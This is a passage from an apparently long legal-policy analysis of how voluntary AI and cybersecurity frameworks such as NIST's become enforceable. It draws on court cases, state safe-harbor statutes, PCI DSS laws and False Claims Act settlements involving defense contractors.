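The share of sentences within the range fell to 41.9 percent in 2022 before recovering. It also varies widely between districts, even though their judges have to consider the same manual. In 2025 it was 76.4 percent in the Western District of Texas, which includes El Paso, and 11.8 percent in the Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco. Part of that gap probably comes from the mix of cases, because judges across the country stay within the range more often for immigration crimes (69.8 percent) than for drug trafficking (29 percent).

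In November 2025 the Commission removed most of the exceptions, explaining in its *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) that courts had increasingly turned to the statute's own factors. A judge now calculates the range and then considers those factors. The range remains the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026).

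So guidance can apparently influence people who are free to reject it. The figures do not prove this, since some judges would have chosen the same sentences without any guidelines, and judges had also spent 18 years under binding ones. The setting also matters, because a judge gives reasons in open court and either side may be able to appeal, while a company reads NIST's framework in private.

### Who can sue, and what they win

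In each of these cases, someone with a grievance could bring it before a judge. Getty was a losing bidder, a Colorado county and several environmental groups challenged the railway, and Bridges was a member of the public. A federal defendant can usually appeal a sentence, although many give up that right in a plea deal.

The remedies they won differed greatly. Getty won the strongest one. The court canceled the award to Citicorp and ordered new bids, partly because the agency had also wrongly refused to let him improve his offer. Bridges won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, but he had also won on privacy grounds, so his case does not show what remedy he would have received for the failure of due regard alone.

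*Seven County* makes a remedy harder to get. The Supreme Court said that even if an agency's environmental report is deficient, a court need not cancel the project's approval unless there is reason to believe that a fuller report might have led the agency to reject the project. This is hard to show when the agency wanted to approve it. If courts applied the same rule to companies, a firm that skipped the framework could defend itself by arguing that considering it would not have changed the firm's decision.

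### Directors who must consider everyone

Corporate law has its own "shall consider" duty. Most US states let a business register as a benefit corporation, which pursues a public benefit as well as profit. Under the model law that many of them copied, directors "shall consider" how their decisions affect employees, customers, the community and the environment. Delaware instead requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Under the reasoning in *Weyerhaeuser*, "balance" requires more than "consider." Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware benefit corporations.

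Few people can enforce either version. Under the model law, generally only the company, its directors and shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the stock can sue. The employees and neighbors whose interests the directors must consider cannot sue unless the company's charter lets them, and the company is not liable for damages for failing to pursue its public benefit. Delaware also requires shareholders who sue to own 2 percent of the stock or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Its law protects a director whose decision was informed and disinterested, unless nobody of sound judgment would have approved it.

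Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and no court appears to have held a director liable since then for failing to consider someone's interests. Directors may well take the duty seriously, but we can't tell from the court record, because the people most likely to notice a breach can't sue over it.

A company that deploys AI under a clause like Montana's has even less to fear. The rulings against agencies depended on a record that the agency had to produce and a plaintiff with the right to sue, and the company may face neither. If the company were sued over something else, a manager could testify to having thought about the framework at length. A jury might not believe the manager, but the rule that stopped Getty's opponents from inventing reasons after the decision applies to agencies, not companies. The agency cases are more relevant to laws that place the duty on the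 government, such as the federal health regulator's duty to consider a company's security practices.

Courts defer to agencies partly because Congress has given them decisions to make. A water utility that uses AI has no such authority from the legislature, which favors enforcement. In the unlikely event that a case reached a judge, the judge would have less reason to accept the utility's view of how much consideration was enough.

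### The reply from pension law

Courts routinely examine the reasoning of pension trustees, who are often private people working for private companies. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires anyone who manages a workplace retirement plan to act prudently. Under a Labor Department regulation, these managers, called fiduciaries, meet this duty for an investment decision if they give "appropriate consideration" to the relevant facts and then act accordingly. The regulation describes one way to satisfy the statute, but courts have used it to explain what prudence requires.

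*Tatum v. RJR Pension Investment Committee* shows how far such a duty can reach. In 1999 the conglomerate RJR Nabisco separated its tobacco business from its food business. The tobacco company's retirement plan still held two funds invested in Nabisco stock, and a group of employees decided to eliminate them. The group met for an hour at most and did no real research into whether or when to sell. The plan sold the shares in January 2000, after their prices had fallen sharply. Within a year one of the two stocks had more than tripled, and Richard Tatum, an employee who had held both funds, sued on behalf of the plan's members.

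No law required the group to keep the kind of file an agency keeps. Tatum's lawyers reconstructed the decision from company documents and the testimony of the people involved. The trial judge found that the company had breached its duty by hardly investigating. The judge still ruled for RJR, because a prudent fiduciary *could* have made the same decision.

In 2014 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which covers North Carolina and neighboring states, said that this test was too easy to meet, because a prudent person *could* have done many things. The court held that once employees prove that a fiduciary failed to investigate and that the plan lost money, the fiduciary has to prove that a prudent one *would* have made the same decision. This is close in practice to the question in *Seven County*, whether proper thought would have changed the result, but here the party that failed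 to investigate has the burden of proof.

The employees still lost. The trial judge reconsidered the evidence and found that a prudent fiduciary would probably have sold the shares when RJR did, mainly because a single-company fund is risky for a retirement plan. The appeals court agreed in 2017, 15 years after Tatum sued. Other appeals courts have disagreed about who should bear this burden, so the same employees might have had a harder case elsewhere.

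*Tatum* therefore shows that courts can use the ordinary tools of a lawsuit to review what happens inside a private company. They can count uncertainty against the company if its own carelessness created it. A fiduciary who may have to explain a one-hour meeting under oath also has a good reason to hold a better one, whoever would win the case.

But Tatum could use those tools only because Congress, through ERISA, let plan members sue and made careless fiduciaries personally liable for a plan's losses. The Labor Department can sue too. Members' right to sue still has limits. In *Thole v. U.S. Bank* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that retirees could not sue over their pension plan's allegedly terrible investments, because the plan had paid their fixed pensions in full and would owe them the same amount whether they won or lost.

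Someone harmed by AI at a Montana power plant would have a much harder case, probably with only a negligence claim. Unlike Tatum, they would ordinarily have to prove that reading NIST's framework would have changed the result.

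## Can a company break a voluntary framework?

Replacing "consider" with "comply with" would make a clause like Montana's stricter only if the framework contains something a company can fail to do. Ohio's right-to-compute bill comes close to saying "comply with", since it calls for a policy that "conforms to" a recognized framework. If an Ohio operator picked NIST's framework, its chance of violating the bill would depend on the wording of the 72 subcategories, some of which are much firmer than others.

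### What a breach would look like

Map 1.5 of NIST's framework reads, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." A recruiting firm that screens applicants with AI could comply by writing down, for example, what share of qualified applicants it is prepared to reject by mistake. An investigator could ask for the document, and a firm that had none would have failed to comply. But NIST sets no limit on that share, so a firm that wrote 40 percent would satisfy Map 1.5 just as well as one that wrote 1 percent.

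Manage 2.4 calls for ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" an AI system whose results don't fit its intended use, and for staff who know whose job that is. It is the framework's closest equivalent to the off switch that Montana's legislature dropped, and an inspector could test it in much the same way. The inspector could also ask a water utility's night shift who has the authority to take control of the pumps from the AI. If nobody knew, the utility would be in breach. It would be harder to fault a utility that had a switch and didn't use it, because the utility defines the system's intended use. NIST also sets no time limit, so a shutdown that takes two days might comply.

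NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework, is more detailed. Dhiman notes that it covers twelve areas of risk and proposes more than 200 actions. One action, attached to Govern 1.3, is to set minimum thresholds for a system's performance and review them before approving its release. A hospital might require its patient chatbot to answer 95 percent of test questions correctly. If it then released a chatbot that scored 91 percent, its own records would prove the failure. But the hospital could have chosen 90 percent or skipped the action, since the profile only suggests it.

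So an inspector could catch a company that lacked the right documents, roles or controls, but could rarely show that its AI was too dangerous. Saparning (2026) likewise argues in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that an organization can follow the whole framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid.

One passage in the framework comes close to a prohibition. NIST advises that if a system presents unacceptable risks, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage them. The organization usually decides which risks are unacceptable, but NIST gives examples, including severe harms that are "actually occurring." A company that kept a system running while it was seriously injuring people would have trouble arguing that it had followed this advice.

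Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, leave developers of large AI models less discretion. Their guide, published by the University of California, Berkeley, treats certain subcategories as minimum expectations, including setting limits on acceptable risk, having testers attack the model to find dangerous capabilities, and checking the results before each major decision to go ahead. A legislature could likewise name the subcategories that a company may not skip, though the company would still set most of the numbers.

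### Choi's objection

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025) that courts can't use NIST's risk frameworks to measure reasonable care, because the frameworks "do not dictate any particular set of conduct." He considers this a deeper problem than loose wording.

Choi's main example comes from the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST first published in 2014 and which uses the same general method as the AI framework. One of its subcategories advises organizations to fix newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. For details, NIST refers readers to three controls in another publication, each of which leaves a blank for the organization to fill in. The organization chooses its metrics, how often it checks its systems and how quickly it repairs a flaw. A company could allow itself either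 a day or a year for repairs and still follow the guidance.

The Cybersecurity Framework also describes four tiers of readiness, from "partial" to "adaptive." Choi objects that nobody can compare one company's Tier 1 with another's, and that the tiers don't reflect how likely a failure is. Almost any company can therefore call itself an adopter without changing anything, and adoption usually just means writing a justification for what the company already does.

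Choi thinks it makes little sense for lawmakers to treat compliance with such a framework as proof of reasonable care, as he thinks Ohio did in its 2018 safe harbor for companies that suffer data breaches. He is almost as skeptical of the reverse argument, that a company that ignores the framework must be careless, because there is no clear evidence that noncompliance leads to worse outcomes.

That evidence would be hard to get. Federal agencies have had to use a similar NIST risk framework since the 2000s. Choi cites critics who called it a paperwork exercise and noted that security incidents rose by more than 1,120 percent between 2006 and 2014. But both attacks and the reporting of them were increasing in those years, so the figure is weak evidence of whether the framework helped.

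Choi traces the vagueness to NIST's history. Under a 1965 law, NIST's predecessor wrote uniform computing standards for the federal government. It issued 27 in the first decade, mostly on simple matters such as magnetic tape and codes for counties, and 97 more in the second, on subjects that included programming languages and encryption. Almost none are still in force. Choi infers that the agency looked hard for agreement on what good software development involves and didn't find it, and that another agency is therefore unlikely to do better.

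This is a good argument about software quality in general, but it doesn't apply to everything NIST writes. Choi exempts some of its cryptography guidance. He also says the benchmarks, test methods and auditing tools NIST has planned for AI would offer "real promise of meaningful standardization" if it completed them.

### The FTC's answer

Companies often asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, whether complying with the Cybersecurity Framework meant they were doing what the FTC required. In a blog post, FTC staff answered that there was "really no such thing" as complying with the framework, because it has no specific requirements (FTC, 2016).

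The staff agreed with Choi up to this point, but they went on to match the framework's five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) with failures the agency had alleged in its own cases. Twitter had given almost all of its employees administrative control of its system, although the framework advises limiting access. The restaurant chain Dave & Buster's had no system for detecting intruders. The hotel company Wyndham hadn't watched for malware used in an earlier attack, and hackers broke in three times over 21 months and exposed more than 619,000 card numbers.

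In each case the FTC asked whether the company's security was reasonable, given its size, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. A flexible framework can help answer that question even if nobody can comply with it, because it lists the precautions a careful company would at least have considered. Choi cites law professor William McGeveran, who holds this more favorable view and sees broad agreement among security experts on the core of a duty to protect data.

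The match is weaker than the post implies. Several of the complaints predate the framework, and most of the cases settled before a judge decided whether the security was unreasonable. Still, the overlap suggests that NIST's framework included precautions that a regulator already thought it careless to omit. The framework is therefore more useful for showing that a company was careless than for showing that it was careful. Choi's demand for evidence about outcomes is fair in a borderline case, but a judge hardly needs a statistical study to see the danger in giving nearly every employee control of the system.

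A reasonableness standard may be clear enough for judging what a company has done, though, and still be too vague for an order about what it must do next. After a file with the personal data of about 9,300 patients leaked from LabMD, a medical testing company, the FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the order in *LabMD v. FTC*. Courts can punish a company for disobeying such an order, and the judges held that LabMD couldn't know what would count as disobedience. The FTC responded by writing specific safeguards into its later orders, such as encryption and yearly training. A state attorney general who asked a court to order a company to "follow the NIST AI RMF" could run into the same objection.

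### A card security standard that became state law

Some outside standards are definite enough to enforce. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), issued by a council that the major card companies founded in 2006, applies to businesses that handle card payments. *Demystifying the FTC's Reasonableness Requirement* (Abitbol, 2016) quotes a practitioner who describes NIST's framework as a guideline but says PCI DSS was largely "designed to be an auditable standard."

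The difference is clearest for software flaws, where NIST left the blanks that Choi complains about. The current card standard requires companies to install patches for critical flaws within one month of release. It also requires an outside scan for vulnerabilities at least every three months and, in most cases, passwords of at least 12 characters. A business must not keep a card's three-digit security code after the bank has authorized the payment. Some judgment remains, mainly in deciding which flaws are critical, but an auditor can check most of these requirements quickly.

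A 2009 Nevada law says that a business in the state that accepts payment cards "shall comply with the current version" of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A company that doesn't comply breaches a legal duty, and the attorney general or a district attorney can ask a court to stop the violation. The same section gives companies that comply a safe harbor from damages after a data breach, unless the breach resulted from gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

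The Nevada law's effect is less clear. Merchants already had to follow the card standard under their contracts with banks, which can pass on fines from the card networks. Nevada officials have not enforced the clause by itself in any well-known case.

In 2007, Minnesota had instead copied one of the card industry's rules into a statute without naming the standard. A merchant may not keep a card's security code, PIN data or full magnetic stripe contents after a payment is authorized, or for more than 48 hours after authorization if it is a debit payment with a PIN. A merchant that breaks this rule and is then hacked must repay banks the reasonable cost of replacing cards and covering fraud. A 2010 Washington State law also lets banks recover the cost of new cards from careless businesses, but it exempts a business that passed a card-standard assessment within the year before the breach.

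Banks sued under Minnesota's law after hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013. In December 2014 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claims, including the one under that law, and a year later Target agreed to pay $39.4 million to settle with banks and credit unions. The banks had also sued for ordinary negligence, so it is hard to say how much the statute contributed to the settlement. But the statute gave the banks a specific rule to point to, and Montana's AI clause contains no such rule.

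A precise standard can still miss security weaknesses. Target's chief executive said that the company was certified under the card standard in September 2013, about two months before the theft began.

### Defense contractors and the False Claims Act

The strongest enforcement of a NIST document comes from military contracts. NIST Special Publication 800-171 lists security requirements for companies and universities that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. It is guidance on its own, but a standard clause in defense contracts makes it binding. The version the Pentagon uses has 110 requirements, such as using a second login step besides a password, protecting systems against malicious code and keeping a written security plan.

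The Pentagon also scores compliance. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on the requirement's importance. The lowest possible score is −203. Some requirements are loosely worded (contractors must update their security plans "periodically"), but a contractor that reports a score has made a statement that someone can prove false.

A contractor that promised to follow NIST's requirements may violate the False Claims Act if it bills the government while hiding that it doesn't follow them, and if the failure was important enough to affect payment. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone stole data. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. An insider can file the suit on the government's behalf and usually receives 15 to 30 percent of any money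 recovered.

The Justice Department announced several settlements of this kind in 2025. In March, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that the true score was −142, but it didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. The government also alleged that the company had gone years without a written security plan for its systems.

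In May, Raytheon, its parent company RTX and Nightwing, which had bought the business involved, agreed to pay $8.4 million. The government alleged that from 2015 to 2021 Raytheon worked on 29 military contracts and subcontracts using an internal system that lacked required safeguards and a security plan. A former Raytheon engineering director, who had brought the suit, received more than $1.5 million.

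Aero Turbine, which maintains jet engines for the Air Force, and its private equity owner agreed in July to pay $1.75 million over allegations that they had failed to put NIST's requirements in place and had given a software company in Egypt access to sensitive defense files. The two companies received credit for reporting the problem themselves.

Georgia Tech's research arm settled with the government for $875,000 in September. The government said that a university laboratory that studied cybersecurity for the Pentagon had no antivirus software on its computers until December 2021, and that the university had reported a security score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist.

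No court ruled on these allegations, and the settlements are small compared with what a company like RTX earns. Even so, the cases meet most of the tests of a real duty. A contractor can break the requirements, insiders have a financial reason to expose it, and the sanction is money. The evidence is weaker on the remaining test, whether contractors have become more secure. The Pentagon evidently didn't think self-reported scores were enough, because in November 2025 it began to phase in a certification program that requires outside assessments for many contracts.

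These cases also limit Choi's argument. NIST wrote both SP 800-171 and the AI framework, so its involvement doesn't make a document too vague to enforce. SP 800-171 is easier to enforce because NIST wrote it for a customer that could demand compliance, and the Pentagon added the scoring system and a signature. Information security is also older than AI risk management, and experts agree more about its basic precautions. A state could still copy part of this approach by requiring companies to report to an official which of NIST's subcategories they have carried out. A false report would then be a clear violation, even if the subcategories were vague.

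### Which version counts

A law that cites an outside document can use a fixed reference, which adopts one edition, or a moving reference, which adopts whatever edition is current. Nevada's card law and Montana's consider clause both use moving references.

Federal agencies generally have to use fixed references when they incorporate a document into a regulation. The law then goes out of date, and some workplace safety rules still cite industry standards from the 1960s. A moving reference avoids this, but it lets people outside the legislature change the law without a vote.

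The Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down a moving reference for that reason in *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017). State law required doctors to rate injured workers' impairment using the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. A doctor using the sixth edition rated Mary Ann Protz's impairment from a knee injury at 10 percent. Because that was below the law's 50 percent threshold for total disability, her employer could move her to a category with a time limit on benefits. The court held that the legislature had handed its power to a private association, which could make the test harder or easier at any time. Lawmakers responded in 2018 by naming the sixth edition in the law and lowering the threshold to 35 percent.

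Not every court would agree. Many states require new lawyers to have graduated from a school accredited by the American Bar Association, and courts have generally accepted this, partly because the association accredits schools for its own reasons and not to write state law. NIST could make a similar argument about its AI framework. NIST is also a public agency, but it is federal, so a state legislature has no more control over it than over a private organization.

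The objection is weaker for a consider clause than for a duty to comply. Nevada businesses have to change their practices when the card companies revise their standard, but a Montana deployer can consider whatever NIST adds and reject it.

Even so, the current revision could matter, because one of the subjects that the White House told NIST to remove takes up a whole category of the framework. That category, Govern 3, calls on organizations to prioritize "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risk. If NIST deletes or rewrites it, the guidance that Montana's deployers must consider will change without a vote by the state's legislature. If the law referred only to version 1.0, the category would stay.

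NIST hasn't announced a date for the new version, and no draft of it appears to be public. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a separate profile on AI in critical infrastructure, which would direct operators toward "specific risk management practices to consider." Montana's clause is aimed at the same operators. But the clause refers to the latest version of the framework, so a lawyer could argue that a profile is a companion document that deployers are free to ignore.

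The Pentagon faced the same problem with SP 800-171. Its contract clause required the version in effect when it invited bids, so a new edition would have applied to new contracts automatically. Just before NIST published a third revision in May 2024, the Pentagon told contractors to keep using the second. The third revision also introduced blanks for organizations to fill in, much like those Choi criticizes. In April 2025 the Pentagon published its own values for them. A state that wanted to make NIST's AI framework enforceable could do the same, leaving less for each company to decide.

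### Lawsuits without any clause

In an ordinary negligence suit, an expert witness usually presents the framework to the jury. If a resident sued the water utility over an overdose, the resident's expert could testify that careful operators maintain a way to switch such a system off, and cite Manage 2.4 in support. The utility could respond with its own expert, or with evidence that it had a different safeguard.

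In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring predicts that a newer NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, could play a similar role as a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and plaintiffs, although NIST had published it only as a preliminary draft. Law firms have an interest in telling clients to prepare, but the prediction is plausible because plaintiffs can cite a draft without anyone's permission.

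A company that follows common practice can still be held liable. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals decision. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed forecasts that had sent other tugs to shelter. The owners argued that most tug companies didn't supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, writing that courts "must in the end say what is required" because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

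For AI, the ruling means that a company can't rely on its competitors doing no better, or on having followed a framework they all helped to write. The radios mattered because they were cheap and available and would have warned the captains. Similarly, if NIST publicly recommends a precaution, a company will find it hard to claim that nobody knew about it, even if the recommendation is too vague to count as a rule. Choi's criticism doesn't really address this use of a framework.

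Negligence per se makes the plaintiff's case much easier. In many states, a person who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court applied this rule to a man who drove a buggy at night without the lights the law required, so the jury could not decide that driving without them was reasonable. Other states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence, or presume negligence but let the defendant rebut it.

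A voluntary framework can't produce negligence per se, since it isn't a law. A statute that makes the framework binding might, but only if it is specific enough to replace the jury's judgment about what was reasonable. In data breach lawsuits, for example, victims have often relied on the FTC Act, which bans "unfair" business practices without listing them. In 2019 a federal judge in Georgia let consumers use that ban for a negligence per se claim against the credit bureau Equifax. But a federal appeals court refused to let a customer base a negligence claim against the grocery company SuperValu on the Act, because Congress had left enforcement to the FTC. In the Target case, the banks cited a Minnesota statute that specified which card data a retailer had to delete and when, and the judge let their negligence per se claim go ahead.

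## Cybersecurity safe harbors and their record in court

Ohio was the first state to offer companies a defense against data breach lawsuits in return for following frameworks like NIST's. The idea grew out of a 2012 breach at Nationwide, an Ohio insurance company, that exposed more than a million people's records. Regulators and attorneys general investigated for five years, according to *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026), a comparison of the state laws. The negotiators repeatedly asked what counts as reasonable security, and none of them could answer. Mike DeWine, then Ohio's attorney general, asked a group of outside experts for advice. They thought trying to scare businesses into better security hadn't worked, and proposed rewarding them instead.

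Ohio's governor signed the Data Protection Act on August 3, 2018, and it took effect that November. Legislators later borrowed its design for AI.

### How Ohio's defense works

The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* requires a company that wants the defense to "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity program. The program needs administrative, technical and physical safeguards, which could mean staff training, encryption and a locked server room. The company must design the program to keep personal data confidential, guard against threats the company can anticipate, and keep out intruders who could use the data for identity theft or fraud.

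The strictest part of a law like Ohio's is the requirement that a company "comply with" its own cybersecurity program. Equifax, the credit bureau, required staff to patch critical flaws within 48 hours, but in 2017 hackers stole the data of about 147 million people through a flaw it had left unpatched for months. Under such a law, Equifax would have had trouble showing that it complied with its program, however well the program was written.

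The program must also "reasonably conform" to a recognized framework. A company can choose NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the NIST requirements that defense contractors follow, the ISO 27000 family of security standards, or one of three other options, and it can combine them. A hospital or bank can instead conform to the security rules in the federal laws that govern it, but then it must conform to all of those rules. A merchant that relies on the payment card standard, PCI DSS, must also conform to another framework. When a publisher revises a framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

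The drafters wrote that a program "conforms" to NIST's framework but "complies" with PCI DSS. Curtiss reports that they avoided "compliance" for the frameworks because those are so general. FTC staff had said something similar two years earlier.

Under Ohio's safe harbor, the right scale for a security program depends on the company's size and complexity, its activities, the sensitivity of its data, the cost of security tools and the resources it has. A dentist's office therefore doesn't have to match a bank. This is sensible, but the two sides in a lawsuit can dispute each of the five factors.

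A company that proves all this defeats any tort claim that a data breach resulted from its failure to use reasonable security controls. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, and negligence is the usual one in these cases. If the program protects only "personal information", roughly a name plus something like a Social Security number, the defense covers only breaches of that information. The company can widen the defense by also protecting other unencrypted data that could identify people and expose them to fraud.

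The defense does not cover many claims. Customers can still sue under federal statutes, for breach of contract, or for unjust enrichment, where a company unfairly kept a benefit at their expense. The defense probably would not cover a patient's suit over surgery delayed by a ransomware attack, because the Act defines a data breach as the theft of data that creates a risk of fraud. The attorney general can also still sue. Curtiss notes that the drafting group tried and failed to include protection from the attorney general, which is striking because the Nationwide investigations had prompted the law.

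Under a separate section of the Ohio Revised Code, *Affirmative defense*, insurance companies get the same tort defense for following a chapter of security rules that already binds them. The state's insurance regulator can take action against an insurer that ignores those rules, while an online store that ignores every framework only gives up the defense.

### Why nobody can violate the Act

*Substitute Senate Bill Number 220* (Ohio General Assembly, 2017), which became the Act, ends with a section that was not included in the state's code. That section states that the law does not "create a minimum cybersecurity standard that must be achieved" and that courts should not read it as imposing liability on businesses that don't comply. The code also rules out a private right of action.

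To reassure business owners, Senator Bob Hackett, the bill's sponsor, said it contained no standard "that can be violated and consequently added to a lawsuit," Daily Legal News reported. Without that language, a victim might have claimed negligence per se against a company that fell short. By contrast, some states have passed laws requiring "reasonable" security, for example from makers of internet-connected devices (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023). A manufacturer can break such a law, even if people disagree about when it has.

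So the Act creates no safety duty, and it can benefit the public only if companies improve their security to earn the defense.

Victims can still cite NIST's framework as evidence, as they could before 2018. The Act may help them a little, since an expert witness could point out that Ohio's legislature recognizes these frameworks. The company's lawyer would cite the bill's last section in response, and no court appears to have settled the point.

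### What other states offer

Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) lists nine states with some form of cybersecurity safe harbor law as of April 2026. They include Nevada, whose payment card law predates Ohio's. The newest of these laws is Oklahoma's, which passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

| State and start date | Who qualifies | What they must do | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
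| Utah, May 2021 | Any person or business | Follow a listed framework, applicable security regulations, or their own "reasonable security program" | A defense to claims over weak security, a poor response or poor notice |
| Connecticut, October 2021 | Businesses that handle personal data | Conform to a listed framework | No punitive damages in tort cases, except after gross negligence or willful or wanton conduct |
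| Iowa, July 2023 | Businesses that handle personal data | Conform to a listed framework; Iowa also sets a spending test | A defense to tort claims |
| Tennessee, May 2024 | Private organizations | Nothing specific | No class action liability, except after gross negligence or willful and wanton misconduct |
| Tennessee, July 2025 | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Conform to NIST's Privacy Framework | A defense to claims under that privacy law |
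| Texas, September 2025 | Businesses with fewer than 250 employees | Meet requirements that grow with size | No exemplary (punitive) damages |
| Nebraska, September 2025 | Private organizations | Nothing specific | No class action liability, except after willful, wanton or gross negligence |
| Oklahoma, January 2026 | Anyone who holds computerized personal data | Use "reasonable safeguards" and give notice of breaches | No civil penalties, and a defense to suits under the breach notification law |

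Utah's safe harbor is the most generous to companies. The *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) covers contract claims as well as torts, and a company only has to "reasonably" comply with its own cybersecurity program. The program doesn't have to follow an outside framework if it has certain features, such as staff training and risk assessments. A company can also choose Utah law in its customer contracts and claim the defense in another state's courts, though those courts may not accept it.

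Utah takes the defense away from a company that had "actual notice" of a threat, failed to take known steps against it in a reasonable time, and then suffered a breach because of it. This exception would probably have applied to Equifax, which received a federal warning about the flaw roughly two months before the theft began. But a company's own risk assessment doesn't count as notice. This encourages companies to look for weaknesses without fear of creating evidence, but it also protects a company that finds a serious weakness and doesn't fix it.

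Iowa uses a formula to decide whether a program is big enough. The program must cost at least as much as the company's "maximum probable loss," which the company calculates by multiplying the possible damage from a breach by the probability of that damage. If a breach could do $10 million of damage and has a 5 percent chance of happening, the program must cost at least $500,000. A company that puts the chance at 1 percent needs to spend only $100,000, and an outsider would struggle to prove that estimate wrong. Curtiss raises this problem and also points out that good security lowers the probability of a breach, and therefore the amount the company has to spend.

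Connecticut's protection from punitive damages may be worth almost nothing. Courts there generally award punitive damages in tort cases only for reckless or intentional wrongdoing, and limit them to about the cost of the lawsuit. The protection does not cover gross negligence or willful conduct, so it is unavailable in most cases where a court could award punitive damages. Connecticut companies also have only six months to adapt to a revised framework.

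The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2610* (2025) has no exception for gross negligence, so it could give small businesses real protection. But its wording is confusing. A business with fewer than 20 employees needs only "simplified requirements" such as password policies and training, yet every program must also conform to a recognized framework. A judge will have to decide whether a business that small must do both. Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, complains in *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* that the law does "little to change the risk calculus."

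Tennessee's 2024 law and Nebraska's similar one protect companies from liability without requiring them to adopt any security measures, although having none at all might count as gross negligence. Holland & Knight (2024) attributes the Tennessee law to the rising cost of class actions and to well-publicized attacks, particularly on healthcare companies, and notes that the law leaves the ordinary duty of reasonable care unchanged.

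*Tennessee Law Restricts Data Breach Class Action Suits* (Donato, 2024) counts Florida and West Virginia among the states that had already passed similar laws, but both states' governors vetoed the bills. Governor Jim Justice vetoed West Virginia's in March 2024, and Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed Florida's that June. DeSantis wrote that the bill would protect companies that only substantially complied with security standards, which would encourage them to do the minimum and could leave consumers without adequate recourse after a breach. He had supported other limits on lawsuits, so he did not object to protecting businesses in general.

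### What happens when a company pleads the defense

Suppose hackers steal 50,000 patient records from an Ohio clinic, and the patients file a class action for negligence and breach of an implied contract. The clinic will probably first ask the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge assumes that the facts in the patients' complaint are true, so Ohio's safe harbor defense is of little use. The clinic can't get the case dismissed just by submitting its written security program and saying it complied.

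If the case goes forward, the clinic files an answer that denies negligence and raises the defense. In discovery, each side can then demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The patients' lawyers will want the program, the audit reports and any emails about postponed repairs. The clinic can hardly refuse, because it has claimed that it conformed to a framework. It may also have to choose between using its investigators' report on the breach and keeping it confidential.

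The clinic can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, but it has to show that no reasonable jury could decide against it. That is difficult when the test is whether a program "reasonably" conforms and each side has hired an expert. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warned early on that conformity may be hard to prove because many of the listed frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. An ISO certificate would help, but it wouldn't prove that the clinic was following its program on the day of the attack. At trial, the clinic would have to prove that it met every condition. If it did, the tort claims would fail (Troutman Pepper, 2021), but the implied contract claim would continue.

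Even without the Act, the clinic could have used much of the same evidence to answer the negligence claim. The defense matters most if a jury would find the clinic careless even though it conformed, as Judge Hand did with the tugboat owners who followed their industry's custom. Ohio's Act prevents victims from winning on that basis, but the company has to prove that it conformed.

### One ruling, from Tennessee

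Web searches for the Ohio, Utah and Tennessee laws by name and section number found only one court decision that applies or rejects any of them, and it concerns Tennessee's limit on class actions. These searches miss most court filings, so a company may well have pleaded Ohio's defense in a case that settled before a judge discussed it. Curtiss also calls the Ohio law untested, but relies on a 2022 article in which Hackett knew of no court test.

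In January 2023, the hacking group LockBit broke into the systems of two companies that run KFC, Taco Bell and other restaurants. It gained access to the names, Social Security numbers and driver's license numbers of an estimated 110,000 current and former employees. Some of them sued in federal court in Tennessee and filed the final version of their complaint on May 20, 2024, one day before the state's new law took effect.

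The companies argued that the law barred the class action because the complaint didn't plausibly allege gross negligence. In August the judge refused to apply the law (*Haney v. Charter Foods North, LLC*, on FindLaw). Tennessee courts presume that a new statute applies only to later events unless it merely changes procedure. This statute raised the level of fault the employees had to prove, so it affected the parties' substantive rights. The judge let the negligence and implied contract claims go ahead, and didn't decide whether the companies' conduct might have been grossly negligent.

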